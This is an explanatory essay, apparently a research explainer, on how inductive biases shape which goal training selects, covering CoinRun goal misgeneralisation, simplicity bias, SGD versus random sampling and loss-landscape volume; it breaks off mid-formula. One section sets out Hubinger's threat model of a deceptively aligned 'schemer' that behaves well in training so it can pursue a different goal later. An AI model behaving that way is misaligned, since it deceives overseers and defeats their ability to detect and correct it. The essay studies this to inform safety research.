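# Inductive biases and path dependence: which goals training selects

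## What does it mean that training selects one goal among many?

Machine learning adjusts a system until it does well on a set of examples or tasks, but more than one kind of system can do well on the same set. An *inductive bias* is whatever makes a learning process more likely to produce one solution than another when both fit the training data equally well. This matters for AI safety because the solutions can have different goals. A system that pursues the goal its developers intended and a system that pursues some other goal can behave alike throughout training and differently afterwards. Researchers disagree about which of them training tends to produce, and about what determines the outcome.

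### A coin at the end of the level

The standard example comes from CoinRun, a small video game that Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) built in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* to measure how well game-playing systems cope with levels they have not played before. A character starts at the far left of a level and a single coin lies at the far right, with obstacles and enemies in between. The coin is the only source of reward. A level ends when the character dies, takes the coin or uses up 1,000 time steps.

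Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a neural network on 100,000 such levels, always with the coin against the right-hand wall. The resulting agent (a system that chooses actions) reliably reached the coin. They then moved the coin to random reachable places. The agent still got past the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin and on to the end of the level. They call this *goal misgeneralisation*, where an agent remains competent in a new situation but appears to pursue the wrong goal.

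An agent that always runs right will hit some coins by accident, so its raw success rate can overstate how much it pursues them. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated Langosco and colleagues' experiment on 50,000 test levels and found that the agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of them. A policy that only moves and jumps rightwards got it in 55.50%. The gap of under four points may only reflect better dodging, and in one level the agent jumps against the right-hand wall forever with the coin in plain view behind it. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, also replicated the result and found that making the coin invisible left the agent's reward almost unchanged. In Langosco and colleagues' own comparison, the agent missed the coin less often than a policy that ignored it would have, so the coin may have influenced the agent slightly, though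 "go right" still accounts for nearly everything it did.

The failure was also easy to reduce. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, the agent went for the coin far more often at test time, and randomizing more levels helped further. In Shah and colleagues' replication, agents trained with the coin scattered over only the rightmost fifth of the level collected coins anywhere.

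The 2% is the smallest share Langosco and colleagues tried, and the share needed to secure the intended goal depends on the task. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) tested three similar maze games. In one, a mouse looks for cheese that usually lies in the top left corner, and ordinary training went wrong until about 10% of levels had the cheese elsewhere. A game with keys and chests also needed about 10%, while a third game, with the cheese usually on a dish, needed about 1%.

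Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove why such a threshold can exist. A *proxy* is a feature or goal that coincides with the intended one in training and can differ from it elsewhere. A level is *distinguishing* if pursuing the proxy there can reduce reward. Suppose distinguishing levels make up a share α of training, and the total reward in any level is scaled to lie between 0 and 1. An agent that pursues the proxy everywhere loses nothing on the ordinary levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so its average shortfall is at most α. Real training finds only approximately optimal agents, within some margin ε of the best. If α is no larger than ε, the proxy-pursuing agent falls within that margin, and the training objective does not exclude it. The theorem establishes only that this outcome is possible. Whether training arrives at that agent depends on something other than the objective,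 which they deliberately leave out of their model.

### Why the data leave the choice open

A neural network is a formula with a very large number of adjustable values, called *parameters*. The *loss* is a number that measures how badly the network does on the training data. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards as in CoinRun, the loss is designed so that lowering it makes well-rewarded actions more likely. *Stochastic gradient descent*, or SGD, takes a small batch of data, computes which direction to change each parameter to lower the loss on that batch, moves all the parameters a small step that way, and repeats the process many times.

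Each of those steps depends on the network's behaviour on training data. Situations unlike any in training (those *outside the training distribution*) don't affect the loss. Two parameter settings that give the same outputs on all the training data therefore have the same loss, even if their outputs elsewhere are very different.

Shah and colleagues give an example without a neural network that is small enough to check by hand. An assistant learns to book flights for Alice by searching for three weights, for price, number of stops and flying at night, that make the flights she chose in the past score higher than the alternatives. She once took a non-stop night flight at a price of 7 units over a one-stop night flight at 4 and a one-stop daytime flight at 8. Another time she took a non-stop night flight at 8 over a one-stop night flight at 5 and a one-stop daytime flight at 7. The weights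 (−1, −5, −3) explain both choices, and they are the true ones, since Alice dislikes paying, strongly dislikes stops, and dislikes night flights. The weights (1, −5, 2) explain both choices just as well, but they describe someone who enjoys expensive flights at night. An assistant with the second set can book the flight that Alice would like least. More choices of the same kind would not help much, but a choice that separates the two hypotheses would, such as one between a cheap and an expensive non-stop flight at the same hour.

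Both sets of weights correspond to *training-compatible goals*, which are goals that would produce the rewarded behaviour if a model pursued them. "Get the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" are both training-compatible in the original CoinRun. If a few training levels put the coin elsewhere, "go to the right-hand end" is only nearly training-compatible.

When several solutions fit the training data, Shah and colleagues attribute the outcome to the model's inductive biases and to random effects such as the initial parameters. Langosco and colleagues guess that these biases may favor a proxy because its features are simpler for the network to learn, or because it leads to reward more often than the intended goal does. They saw something like the second in a game where an agent earns reward for opening chests and needs keys to open them. In training, chests outnumbered keys two to one, so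 nearly every key was useful. When they reversed the proportions, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, although half the keys were useless.

### Function, algorithm and goal

The sentence "the agent learned to go right" can mean at least three things, and switching between these meanings leads to mistakes in arguments about inductive bias.

A network computes a *function*, which in CoinRun is a rule that assigns actions to screen images. Different parameters can give the same function. For example, doubling all three of the flight assistant's weights changes none of its bookings.

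The *algorithm* is the series of internal steps that leads from image to action. A network might rely on a set of reflexes, or it might predict the results of several plans and pick the best, and in principle both could produce the same action for every input. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, use this difference to define an optimiser. A system qualifies only if it searches internally through options for those that score high on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle, but it is not an optimiser because the people who designed it did the searching.

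A *goal* is often just a description that observers attach to behaviour. For Shah and colleagues, behaviour is consistent with a goal if it performs the corresponding task well, whether or not the model represents that goal. Several goals can therefore fit one agent at once. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish the observer's description, which they call the behavioural objective, from the *mesa-objective*, the objective a learned optimiser uses in its search. A system that is not an optimiser has no mesa-objective.

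An observer of the CoinRun agent could describe its goal as "go right" or "go to the wall", and both fit its behaviour equally well as long as the wall is solid. Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, and all 114 times that the agent reached it, the agent passed through and kept going right. The trained system also contains a critic, which estimates future reward and guides the learning of the part that acts. The critic gave its highest values to positions just in front of the wall, and the presence of the coin made no discernible difference to its estimates. The acting part's behaviour suggests that the goal is to go right, while the critic's estimates suggest that it is to reach the wall, so it is not obvious which should count as the goal of the system.

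The agent may also not have had the intended goal available to it. Analysis by Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, suggests that a CoinRun agent's internal state does not represent the coin at all. If that is right, it is misleading to say the agent chose the wall over the coin, because training had given it no reason to register the coin as a separate thing.

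Observers can set a stricter standard for attributing goals to an agent without examining the network's internals. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) proposes testing whether an agent changes its behavior when the outcome is guaranteed. The standard CoinRun agent behaves the same when the coin is guaranteed, so on this test it never intended to get the coin. An agent trained with coins in many places passes, because it stops heading for the end of the level when the coin is right in front of it. The test assumes that the observer and the agent share a causal picture of the game and that the observer can intervene on enough of it. These assumptions are fair for CoinRun but much harder to justify for a large language model.

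In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) test whether the preferences ascribed to an agent predict choices that weren't used to infer them. They trained agents to find an object of a particular shape and colour in a maze, then tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects, with 100 episodes per pair. They used three quarters of the pairs to fit a single score for each object, so that the difference between two scores determines the odds of choosing one object over the other. The scores correctly predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73% of the remaining pairs, although the training objective did not require such consistency. In these toy mazes at least, preferences are a useful summary of behaviour, but they don't explain the algorithm that produces it.

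Many of the mathematical and experimental results on inductive bias describe how likely training is to produce a given function from inputs to outputs, and how simple that function is. Applying these results to the disputed claims about AI systems, which concern goals, takes an extra argument, because models with different goals can produce the same outputs on every training input.

### Three kinds of model with a perfect training record

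In CoinRun, the rival goals call for different actions as soon as someone moves the coin. Evan Hubinger, who co-wrote the 2019 paper on learned optimisation, is more worried about rival goals that call for the same actions in every level. In his talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, he sets the coin problem aside by supposing that developers will eventually train on tasks so varied, and look for failures so thoroughly, that a model has to understand exactly what they want in order to do well. Three kinds of model would still perform perfectly. He illustrates them with an analogy from Buck Shlegeris, another AI safety researcher, in which God looks for people who follow the Bible.

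An *internally aligned* model has the intended goal built into it and acts on it directly. It is like Jesus, who follows the Bible because he already wants what God wants.

A *corrigibly aligned* model has a pointer to the goal instead of the goal itself. It uses its knowledge of the world to work out what its developers want, and does it. Its counterpart is Martin Luther, who studies the Bible closely to learn what it requires of him.

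A *deceptively aligned* model, or schemer, has some other goal. It behaves well because it understands that it is in training and expects good behaviour to let it pursue that goal later. Its counterpart is Blaise Pascal, who would rather do mathematics but follows the Bible because he fears hell.

The fix for the CoinRun agent does not work here. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that developers can train on distinguishing levels once they find them, and they note that other assumptions may be necessary if every level available before deployment is non-distinguishing. A perfect schemer would make every level non-distinguishing, because it would behave well in any level developers could build. Hubinger concludes that only the inductive biases of training can determine which of the three kinds emerges. His conclusion assumes that all three behave identically throughout training. Even then,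 their algorithms would differ, so someone able to read the network's internals might still tell them apart.

There are two broad accounts of how training selects a goal. In the first, training consistently favours certain end points, so similar runs reach much the same solution whatever happens along the way. In the second, called path dependence, early features or chance details of a run can determine where it ends. Hubinger treats the two as separate worlds for the sake of argument and leans slightly towards the first, but grants that there is a continuum between them. Taken alone, the CoinRun results seem to support the first account, since Langosco and colleagues saw the same misgeneralisation across several random seeds (the numbers that fix the chance elements of a training run). Brown and Young's maze experiments give some support to each. Some features of the training object consistently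 drew the agents more strongly than others did, which fits the first account, but preferences from a first stage of training persisted through a second stage that rewarded a different object, which fits the second.

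## Are trained networks biased towards simple functions, and is the optimiser responsible?

If training reaches much the same solution whatever happens along the way, something common to all the runs must favour that solution. It could be SGD, or it could be the network itself, because random parameters produce some functions far more often than others. Much of the research on untrained networks comes from the physicist Ard Louis's group at the University of Oxford. They argue that the common functions are simple, and that trained networks give good answers on new inputs mainly because training preserves this bias towards simple functions. In their view, SGD makes the search fast but has little influence on which function it finds.

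### What a network computes before training

*Deep Learning Generalizes Because the Parameter-Function Map Is Biased Towards Simple Functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) starts from the *parameter-function map*, which takes each setting of a network's parameters to the function the network then computes. Many settings can lead to the same function, and some functions have far more settings than others. Drawing the parameters at random therefore gives each function f a probability P(f). These probabilities make up the network's *prior over functions*, meaning the distribution before any training data are seen.

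They then apply a bound that Dingle, Camargo and Louis had derived for input-output maps of many kinds, including the one from an RNA sequence to its folded shape:

P(f) ≲ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

K(f), the description complexity of f, is in theory the length in bits of the shortest program that prints f's full table of inputs and outputs. No algorithm can compute that length in general, so researchers estimate it using Lempel-Ziv compression, which gives low values to tables full of repeating patterns. The constants a and b depend on the network and not on f, and ≲ means "at most, approximately". If a = 1, a function that takes ten more bits to describe than another has a ceiling 2^10 = 1,024 times lower, and one that takes twenty more bits has a ceiling about a million times lower.

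This is only a ceiling, so it makes complex functions rare without guaranteeing that simple ones are common. For example, the function that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1 is very easy to describe. But a *perceptron*, the simplest kind of neural network, which multiplies each input by a weight and outputs 1 if the total is above a threshold, cannot compute it with any weights, so its probability there is zero. The functions that random drawing produces typically have probabilities near the ceiling (on a logarithmic scale), but there can still be many simple functions that it hardly ever produces.

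The mathematics also does not establish whether neural networks are biased at all. It covers simple maps that send many inputs to the same output, and shows that if such a map produces some outputs more often than others, the more frequent ones are simple. Mingard, Skalse and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Networks Are a priori Biased Towards Boolean Functions with Low Entropy*, add that the rigorous proof holds only for the true, uncomputable K(f), and only when K(f) is large enough. Nobody fully understands why the bound works so well on small systems when K(f) is estimated by compression.

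So the case rests heavily on experiments. Valle Pérez and colleagues used a network with seven inputs, each 0 or 1, two hidden layers of 40 units and a single output of 0 or 1. There are 128 possible inputs, so each function can be written as a string of 128 zeros and ones, and there are 2^128 (about 3 × 10^38) possible functions. In each run they drew random parameters between ten million and ten billion times and counted how often each function appeared. Some functions appeared many times, although even ten billion draws would almost certainly never give the same function twice if all were equally likely. All of the frequent functions had low Lempel-Ziv complexity. The shape of the distribution they drew the parameters from made very little difference.

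They also ranked the functions by frequency and found that the frequencies closely followed Zipf's law, in which the second most common item is half as common as the first, the third a third as common, and so on. If the law holds for all 2^128 functions, the most common has a probability of about 1%, and the probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude. Most of that range is extrapolated, since ten billion draws can cover only about the top ten orders.

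Mingard and colleagues proved that the preference exists for a perceptron with n inputs of 0 or 1, a threshold fixed at zero, and random weights that are as likely to be negative as positive. If t is the number of input combinations for which the perceptron outputs 1, then every value of t from 0 to 2^n − 1 has the same probability, 2^(−n).

The case t = 0 is easy to check. With n = 7, the perceptron outputs 0 for every input only if all seven weights are negative, which has probability (1/2)^7 = 1/128. No other function has t = 0, so this one has the whole 1/128. Exactly seven functions output 1 for a single input, and they share another 1/128, so each has probability 1/896 on average. Many more functions output 1 for about half of the inputs, and all those with the same t share 1/128. A lopsided function is therefore much more likely, on average, than a balanced one. Mingard and colleagues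 also prove that adding layers strengthens this preference in the limit of infinitely wide networks.

Being lopsided is a narrow kind of simplicity, though. The function "copy the last input" is very simple but perfectly balanced. In 100 million draws with n = 7, Mingard and colleagues also saw a preference for such regular patterns among functions with the same t. The strength of that preference depended on the distribution of the weights, whereas the theorem's result does not.

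### How strong the preference has to be

Even if each simple function is much more likely than each complex one, random networks may not be mostly simple, because there are far more complex functions. The number of functions grows roughly as 2^K with complexity K. If a = 1 and the functions' probabilities lie near the ceiling, ten extra bits make each function 1,024 times less likely, but there are also 1,024 times as many of them. The two effects cancel, so a random draw is about as likely to land at one level of complexity as at another. If the preference for simplicity is even somewhat weaker, most random networks compute complex functions.

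Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, weakened the preference for simple functions to see how this would affect trained networks. Each unit in a network applies a fixed curve, the *activation function*, to its total input. They used tanh, an S-shaped curve, because larger random weights then weaken the preference. ReLU, the most common choice in this research, turns negative values into zero and leaves positive ones alone, and with it the preference barely changes whatever the scale of the weights. Their network had ten layers of 40 units and the same seven inputs as before, and they estimated P(f) from 100 million draws.

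When the weights had a standard deviation of 1, the randomly drawn functions were spread almost evenly across levels of complexity, as expected from the cancellation. At a standard deviation of 8, the simplest functions were still about 10^25 times more likely than the average function, by their estimate, but nearly all the functions drawn were complex.

They then trained both versions with a variant of SGD on 64 of the 128 inputs, from 1,000 random starting points, and tested them on the other 64. There are 2^64 functions that fit the training half perfectly, and picking one at random would do no better than chance on the test half. The network with small initial weights did much better than the one with large weights when the target function was simple, and most often learned a function simpler than the target. The network with large weights tended to learn a function more complex than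 the target. Both did badly on very complex targets.

SGD evidently could not make up for the weaker preference. But changing the initial weights also changes where SGD starts, so the poorer results alone don't prove that the prior was the cause. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) give better evidence in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, an earlier version of the same paper. They predicted the outcome of training without using any information about SGD. A function that is wrong on a fraction ε of all inputs fits m random training examples with probability about (1 − ε)^m. If it is wrong on 10% of inputs, it has about one chance in 850 of fitting 64 examples. For each level of complexity, they multiplied the chance of drawing a function at that level by the chance that the most accurate functions at that level would fit the data. The result matched the main pattern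 in what SGD found, for both networks and for several targets and training set sizes.

For networks that classify images, they could not calculate the prediction, but larger initial weights and more layers again made random networks more complex and trained networks less accurate. They could not make the preference for simple functions much stronger than normal, so how networks would behave with a stronger one is unknown. They also suspect that much of the recent progress in large language models comes from inductive biases other than simplicity.

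### Does SGD find what random drawing would find?

If the prior determines the outcome, SGD should find each function about as often as random sampling would. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) compared the two frequencies directly.

P_B(f|S) is the probability that a network with randomly drawn parameters computes the function f, given that it makes no mistakes on the training set S (the B stands for Bayes). If f fits the training data, this equals P(f)/P(S), where P(S) is the total probability of all the functions that fit. Otherwise it is zero. The data therefore rule out some functions but don't change the relative odds of the rest. For example, if f is 1,024 times as likely as g among networks with random parameters and both fit the data, f is still 1,024 times as likely as g among the networks that make no mistakes on S.

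P_SGD(f|S) is the probability that SGD, starting from random parameters and training on the dataset S, ends at the function f. Each experiment estimated it by training between ten thousand and a million networks and counting how often each function came out.

Their main experiment trained a network to tell even digits from odd ones in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The network had two hidden layers of 1,024 units and learned from 10,000 images. Training stopped after the first pass through the data that left no training errors. They identified each function by its labels for 100 test images, which allows about 10^30 functions that all fit the training data. Drawing random parameters until a network labels all 10,000 images correctly is infeasible, so they estimated P_B with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that behaves like a randomly drawn network with infinitely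 wide layers.

They took a million samples each way. The same few tens of functions accounted for 90% of the probability in both. The two probabilities for a given function were usually within a factor of ten of each other, although these functions were many orders of magnitude more likely than the average of 10^(−30). Functions that appeared in both samples accounted for 97.70% of the probability under SGD and 99.96% under random sampling. Average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for random sampling, so SGD did slightly worse here than networks drawn at random from those that fit the training data would have. The two probabilities were similarly correlated for images of clothing, film reviews and radar data, and for several types of network and variants of SGD.

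Mingard and colleagues describe the remaining differences as "second order". With Adam, a popular variant of SGD, the test error was 1.13% when each step used 32 images and 2.67% when it used 512. Making the steps four times larger reduced the error with 512 images to 2.14%. Switching among four variants of SGD also changed the probabilities noticeably.

Whether such differences are small depends on the question. A factor of ten hardly matters for explaining why networks generalise at all, given that almost all of the 10^30 available functions would do badly. But if two training-compatible goals both correspond to functions near the top of the list, a factor of ten can determine which one a developer is likely to get.

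It is also not obvious why SGD should behave like random drawing at all. Mingard and colleagues suggest thinking of P_B as the volume of the region of parameter settings that compute f, and of P_SGD as the share of starting points from which SGD ends up there. If some regions are larger than others by many orders of magnitude, SGD will probably run into the large ones more often, whatever the details of its path. (Measuring the volume around a single trained network takes different tools, which come later.)

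If this explanation is right, the match should get worse when the differences in volume are smaller, and it does. Giving 20% of the training images random labels weakens the preference for low-error functions. When the comparison was repeated with these labels and 50 test images, SGD still found nearly all of the functions that random sampling favoured, but they made up only 24.3% of what it found. The rest were very unlikely under random sampling, and SGD's average error was 13.4%, against 5.80% for random sampling. With correct labels, the match became much closer as the training set grew from 1,000 to 20,000 images. SGD and random sampling therefore agree only for certain combinations of network and data.

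### Guessing until the training error is zero

The Gaussian process represents an infinitely wide network, but real networks are finite. A more direct test is to guess parameters for an actual network until one guess fits all the training data. If networks found this way do about as well on new data as networks trained by SGD, most parameter settings that fit the training data must generalise well, a claim known as the *volume hypothesis*.

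Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, set out to explain why recent tests of the hypothesis had produced opposite results. Chiang and colleagues, who proposed it in 2022, reported support for it. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found that guessed networks did worse than networks trained by SGD without the usual aids to generalisation. They attributed the earlier result to how Chiang and colleagues had initialised the networks and normalised the loss. Yang and colleagues (2026) used a method from molecular dynamics and found that, in many models, networks in most of the low-loss volume generalised about as well as those trained with carefully tuned SGD, or better, although in one of their examples the effect disappeared in wide enough networks.

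Pakman and colleagues noticed that the tests had used very different amounts of data. Peleg and Hein used at most 32 training examples, while Yang and colleagues used much larger training sets. Guessing quickly becomes impractical as the number of examples grows, because a random function fits n yes-or-no labels with a probability of only 2^(−n), which is about one in four billion for 32 labels.

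Pakman and colleagues used networks whose parameters can only be +1 or −1. A network with N parameters then has exactly 2^N possible settings, so volume can be measured by counting settings. They wanted to count the settings that get a given number of training images and a given number of test images right. Their networks had between 76,000 and 152,000 parameters, too many to try every setting, so they estimated the counts with the Wang-Landau algorithm, a technique from statistical physics.

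The algorithm moves through the possible settings by flipping a few parameters at a time, and keeps a running estimate of how common each combination of training and test accuracy is. It always accepts a move to a combination that seems rarer than the current one. It accepts a move to a more common combination with a probability equal to the current combination's estimate divided by the new one's, so if the new combination seems ten times as common, it accepts one such move in ten. Each visit to a combination raises its estimate. Once the algorithm has visited all the combinations about equally often, it starts raising the estimates by smaller amounts, and continues until they settle. The longest run took 645 hours.

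Pakman and colleagues then looked for the most common test accuracy among the settings with no training errors, which is the accuracy that guessing would almost certainly yield. They compared it with the accuracy of the same kind of binary network when trained with either SGD or ordinary gradient descent, which uses all the training data at each step. When the most basic of their three networks sorted images into ten classes, the test accuracies were as follows.

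| Images | Training set | Random sampling | Gradient descent | SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 55.9% |
| Digits | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 78.3% |
| Digits | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 81.7% |
| Clothing | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 56.3% |
| Clothing | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 69.4% |
| Clothing | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 75.7% |

Gradient descent was about 30 points ahead of random sampling with 30 digits and 13.5 points ahead with 600. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimiser's contribution matters most when data are scarce, and that the architecture matters more as data accumulate. This would explain why Peleg and Hein saw a large advantage for SGD and Yang and colleagues mostly did not. It also fits the close match that Mingard and colleagues found with 10,000 images.

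The trend is less clear than the conclusion suggests. Across the three networks, two kinds of images and two training methods, all twelve gaps shrank between 30 and 300 images, but four grew again between 300 and 600. At 600 images, random sampling was still at least five points behind in every case. Gaps in accuracy also tend to shrink as both methods approach 100%, so it helps to compare the number of errors. On digits, the basic network found by random sampling made 1.7 times as many errors as the one trained by gradient descent with 30 training images, and 2.2 times as many with 600. On clothing, the ratio fell. The experiment therefore supports a shrinking advantage but doesn't show it disappearing, and the networks in the 2020 comparison were too different for their results to complete the curve.

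The advantage of gradient learning doesn't seem to come from the randomness of SGD. Ordinary gradient descent, which has no random batches, did better than SGD in 16 of the 18 comparisons.

Pakman and colleagues also doubt that volume is a basic explanation. Whether a setting generalises well depends on the test data, which the training set alone doesn't determine. In CoinRun, for example, "go to the right-hand end" counts as a good solution as long as the test levels keep the coin in its usual place. They prefer to see the large volume of good solutions as a result of simplicity bias, which helps when the right answer is simple.

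### Simplicity bias depends on how the network is built

Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) found in *Neural Redshift* that not all neural networks have a simplicity bias, even though the bound on P(f) is so general that it depends on the network only through a and b. They gave networks random weights, computed their outputs on a regular grid of inputs, and measured how complex the resulting patterns were. Their measures included how well the pattern compresses and how quickly the output varies from point to point.

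Practically all of the ReLU networks computed simple functions, whatever their depth and the size of their weights. With tanh or sine activation functions, complexity rose steeply with more layers or larger weights. Width made no difference. Layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a layer to a standard range, and residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, are standard in modern networks and push towards simplicity or keep it stable. Multiplying signals with one another, as attention layers do, pushes towards complexity. The transformer, the design behind today's large language models, contains all three, and Teney and colleagues found that transformers with random weights produce sequences of low complexity.

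They also built a network with no preference between slowly and rapidly varying functions. With random weights, its output looks like white noise. Gradient descent can train it, but it generalises too poorly to be of practical use. In their other networks, the complexity of the function a network computed before training correlated strongly with its complexity after training. A network that favours complex functions could do better on a task such as modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock. Networks that people use may favour simple functions largely because researchers kept the designs that worked on their data.

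More recent experiments on transformers suggest that the most useful bias varies from task to task. In *Can Transformers Really Do It All?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) replaced the fixed curves in a small transformer with adjustable ones. They tuned the curves for a particular task, using data that wasn't used to train the weights, then froze them and trained new networks from scratch in the usual way. The new networks learned four-digit addition and nested arithmetic two to three times faster. On some tasks, the results of standard transformers varied greatly between random seeds, and the new curves removed most of that variation. Curves made for one task seldom helped with another and often did worse than the standard design.

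One of these tasks was copying a sequence of symbols, where transformers tend to fail on sequences longer than those they trained on. Teney and colleagues started from a transformer variant that can handle slightly longer sequences. They fitted the curves on sequences of up to 15 symbols, but trained the weights only on sequences of up to 10. They then trained new networks with these curves on only the short sequences, and these networks copied sequences of 16 to 20 symbols better than the variant they started from. So changing the architecture changed what the network did outside its training distribution, even though the weights had the same training data.

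The gains were small for ordinary text and code, and curves fitted to one dataset worked about equally well on others. Standard transformers already seem well suited to language. But all of these models were tiny by current standards, and Teney and colleagues acknowledge that the effects of architecture may vanish with more data.

These results support claims about goals even less directly. The experiments used truth tables, image labels and short sequences, and apart from the copying task, the test inputs mostly came from the same source as the training inputs. K(f) measures the complexity of a table of outputs, not of a goal, and a short goal can produce a complicated table when it applies to complicated situations. If an aligned model and a schemer give the same output for every input in the table, they count as one function with one probability, so P(f) cannot favour either. They become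 different functions only when the table includes situations where the schemer would act on its own goal.

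## Do larger and more degenerate regions of the loss landscape win?

The probability P(f) adds up the probabilities of all the parameter settings that compute a function, so it doesn't describe any single setting. Two networks can give the same outputs on every training input but differ in how sensitive those outputs are to small parameter changes. Most small changes may leave one network's outputs unchanged, while almost any may degrade the other's. If training tends to end in larger regions of parameter settings that fit the data, that could determine which of two equally well-fitting goals it selects.

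Researchers picture the loss as the height of a landscape with one horizontal direction for each parameter. A *basin* is a connected region of parameter settings with similarly low loss. It is flat if the parameters can move a long way before the loss rises much, and sharp if they can't. Small differences in width produce enormous differences in volume because there are so many directions. In a network with N parameters, a basin twice as wide as another in every direction has 2^N times the volume. For a network with only 4,810 parameters, that is a factor of about 10^1448.

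### Measuring the room around one network

*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) defines a trained network's *local volume* as the probability that parameters drawn at random from the distribution used to initialize training would land near it and behave almost identically. Two networks behave almost identically if the average KL divergence (a standard measure of how much probability distributions differ) between their predictions is below a cutoff, usually 0.01 nats. The local volume includes only parameter settings that can be reached in a straight line from the trained network without crossing the cutoff.

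To estimate this volume, Scherlis and Belrose pick random directions and search along each for the distance r at which the behaviour changes too much. Ignoring the weighting by the starting distribution, the volume is proportional to the average of r^N over all directions, where N is the number of parameters. With 4,810 parameters, a direction in which r is 1% longer counts about 6 × 10^20 times as much, so the estimate depends almost entirely on the sampled direction with the largest r. A random sample nearly always misses the directions where r is largest overall. They therefore sample flatter directions more often, using information that the Adam optimiser already stores, and correct for the uneven sampling. This raises the estimates a great deal, but they are still best read as lower bounds.

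For Pythia 31M, a language model with 31 million parameters, they estimate a probability of one in 10^360,000,000, which they compare to correctly guessing a particular atom in the observable universe 4.5 million times in a row. Comparisons between networks are more useful than a single estimate. They trained one image classifier normally and "poisoned" another by also rewarding it for doing badly on a separate set of images. Both fitted the ordinary training images, but the poisoned one generalised worse and had a smaller local volume. The difference appeared even when they measured volume on training images that both networks handled equally well, so networks that behave the same in training can have measurably different local volumes. But ordinary training would not have reached the poisoned network, so the experiment doesn't show that volume determines which of two reachable solutions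 ordinary training finds.

The strongest claim about volume is that training samples from the *Bayesian posterior*, which weights each parameter setting by its initial probability and by how well it fits the data. Scherlis and Belrose think this is probably false for real networks, because it fails within a single basin. Gradient descent approaches the bottom much faster along steep directions than along shallow ones, so its end points don't spread over the basin as the posterior does. Equal random noise in every direction would eventually correct this, but the noise in SGD is stronger in steep directions. They find it more plausible that volume determines which basin training ends in, so that SGD is twice as likely to end in a basin with twice the volume, regardless of where in the basin it stops. If a proxy and the intended goal lie in the same basin, this weaker claim doesn't settle which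 one training selects.

Scherlis and Belrose also give an exact way to separate the optimiser's contribution from the effect of volume. For two regions A and B with equally low loss, the odds that training ends in A rather than B are the ratio of their volumes multiplied by the ratio of the average densities with which training fills them. If A is 1,000 times larger but training fills B ten times more densely, training is still 100 times as likely to end in A as in B. The weaker forms of the hypothesis require the volume ratio to matter more than the density ratio. They did not measure the densities, and they say that confirming or refuting any specific version of the hypothesis needs more research.

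### Good solutions in small basins

Even if training favours large basins, the best solution may be in a small one. Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, trained networks on different amounts of data and compared the sizes of their basins on the same small dataset. A network trained on all 60,000 MNIST digits also fits any 60 of them, so it is a valid solution to the 60-digit problem. Its basin in that problem was far smaller than those of networks trained on the 60 digits alone. Yet the networks with the small basins had a test accuracy of 97.7%, against 67.5% for the others.

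On four image datasets, gradient descent consistently found solutions with larger basins than the better solutions that more data would have produced. This is what the volume hypothesis predicts, but it contradicts the popular idea that flatter solutions generalise better. Adding data shrank nearly all the basins, but those of the poorer solutions shrank faster, until a basin that had been too small to find was the largest.

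The pattern did not always hold in two tasks, separating points on a spiral and modular arithmetic, where training sometimes found solutions with smaller basins than those from larger datasets. Fan and colleagues suggest that many small basins can have a large total volume. If so, the hypothesis is hard to test by measuring basins one at a time. They also extended training on modular arithmetic from 500 to 5,000 passes through the data. The training loss barely changed, but test accuracy rose dramatically and the volume fell steadily. Training had apparently moved from a larger region to a smaller one with much the same loss.

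### From volume to the learning coefficient

A local volume depends on the chosen cutoff. *Singular learning theory*, developed by Sumio Watanabe, concerns how fast the volume shrinks as the cutoff becomes stricter. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) explains this with small examples. Suppose a network has two parameters, a and b. If the loss is a² + b², the settings with a loss below a cutoff ε form a disc of area πε. If the loss is a²b², it is zero along both axes, and the area with a loss below ε shrinks roughly as √ε. Making ε 100 times smaller reduces the disc's area by a factor of 100, but reduces the area around the axes by a factor of less than 10.

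The exponent of ε is the *learning coefficient*, λ. It is 1 for the bowl and ½ for the pair of axes. Halving the permitted loss divides the volume by about 2^λ. In an ordinary bowl with d parameters, λ is d/2. It is lower when the solution is *degenerate*, meaning that the parameters can change in many directions without changing what the network does. For example, if a layer ignores one of the units below it, the weights leading into that unit can take any value. The *local learning coefficient* is the value of λ near one solution. A lower value means the solution is more degenerate and, in this sense, simpler.

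Watanabe's main theorem is about Bayesian learning, which does not move a single network downhill. It starts with a probability for every parameter setting, multiplies each by e^(−nL), where L is the average loss of that setting on n examples, and rescales the results to give the posterior. The *free energy* F of a region is minus the logarithm of its total weight before rescaling, so regions with lower free energy have more posterior probability. For large n,

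F ≈ nL + λ ln n

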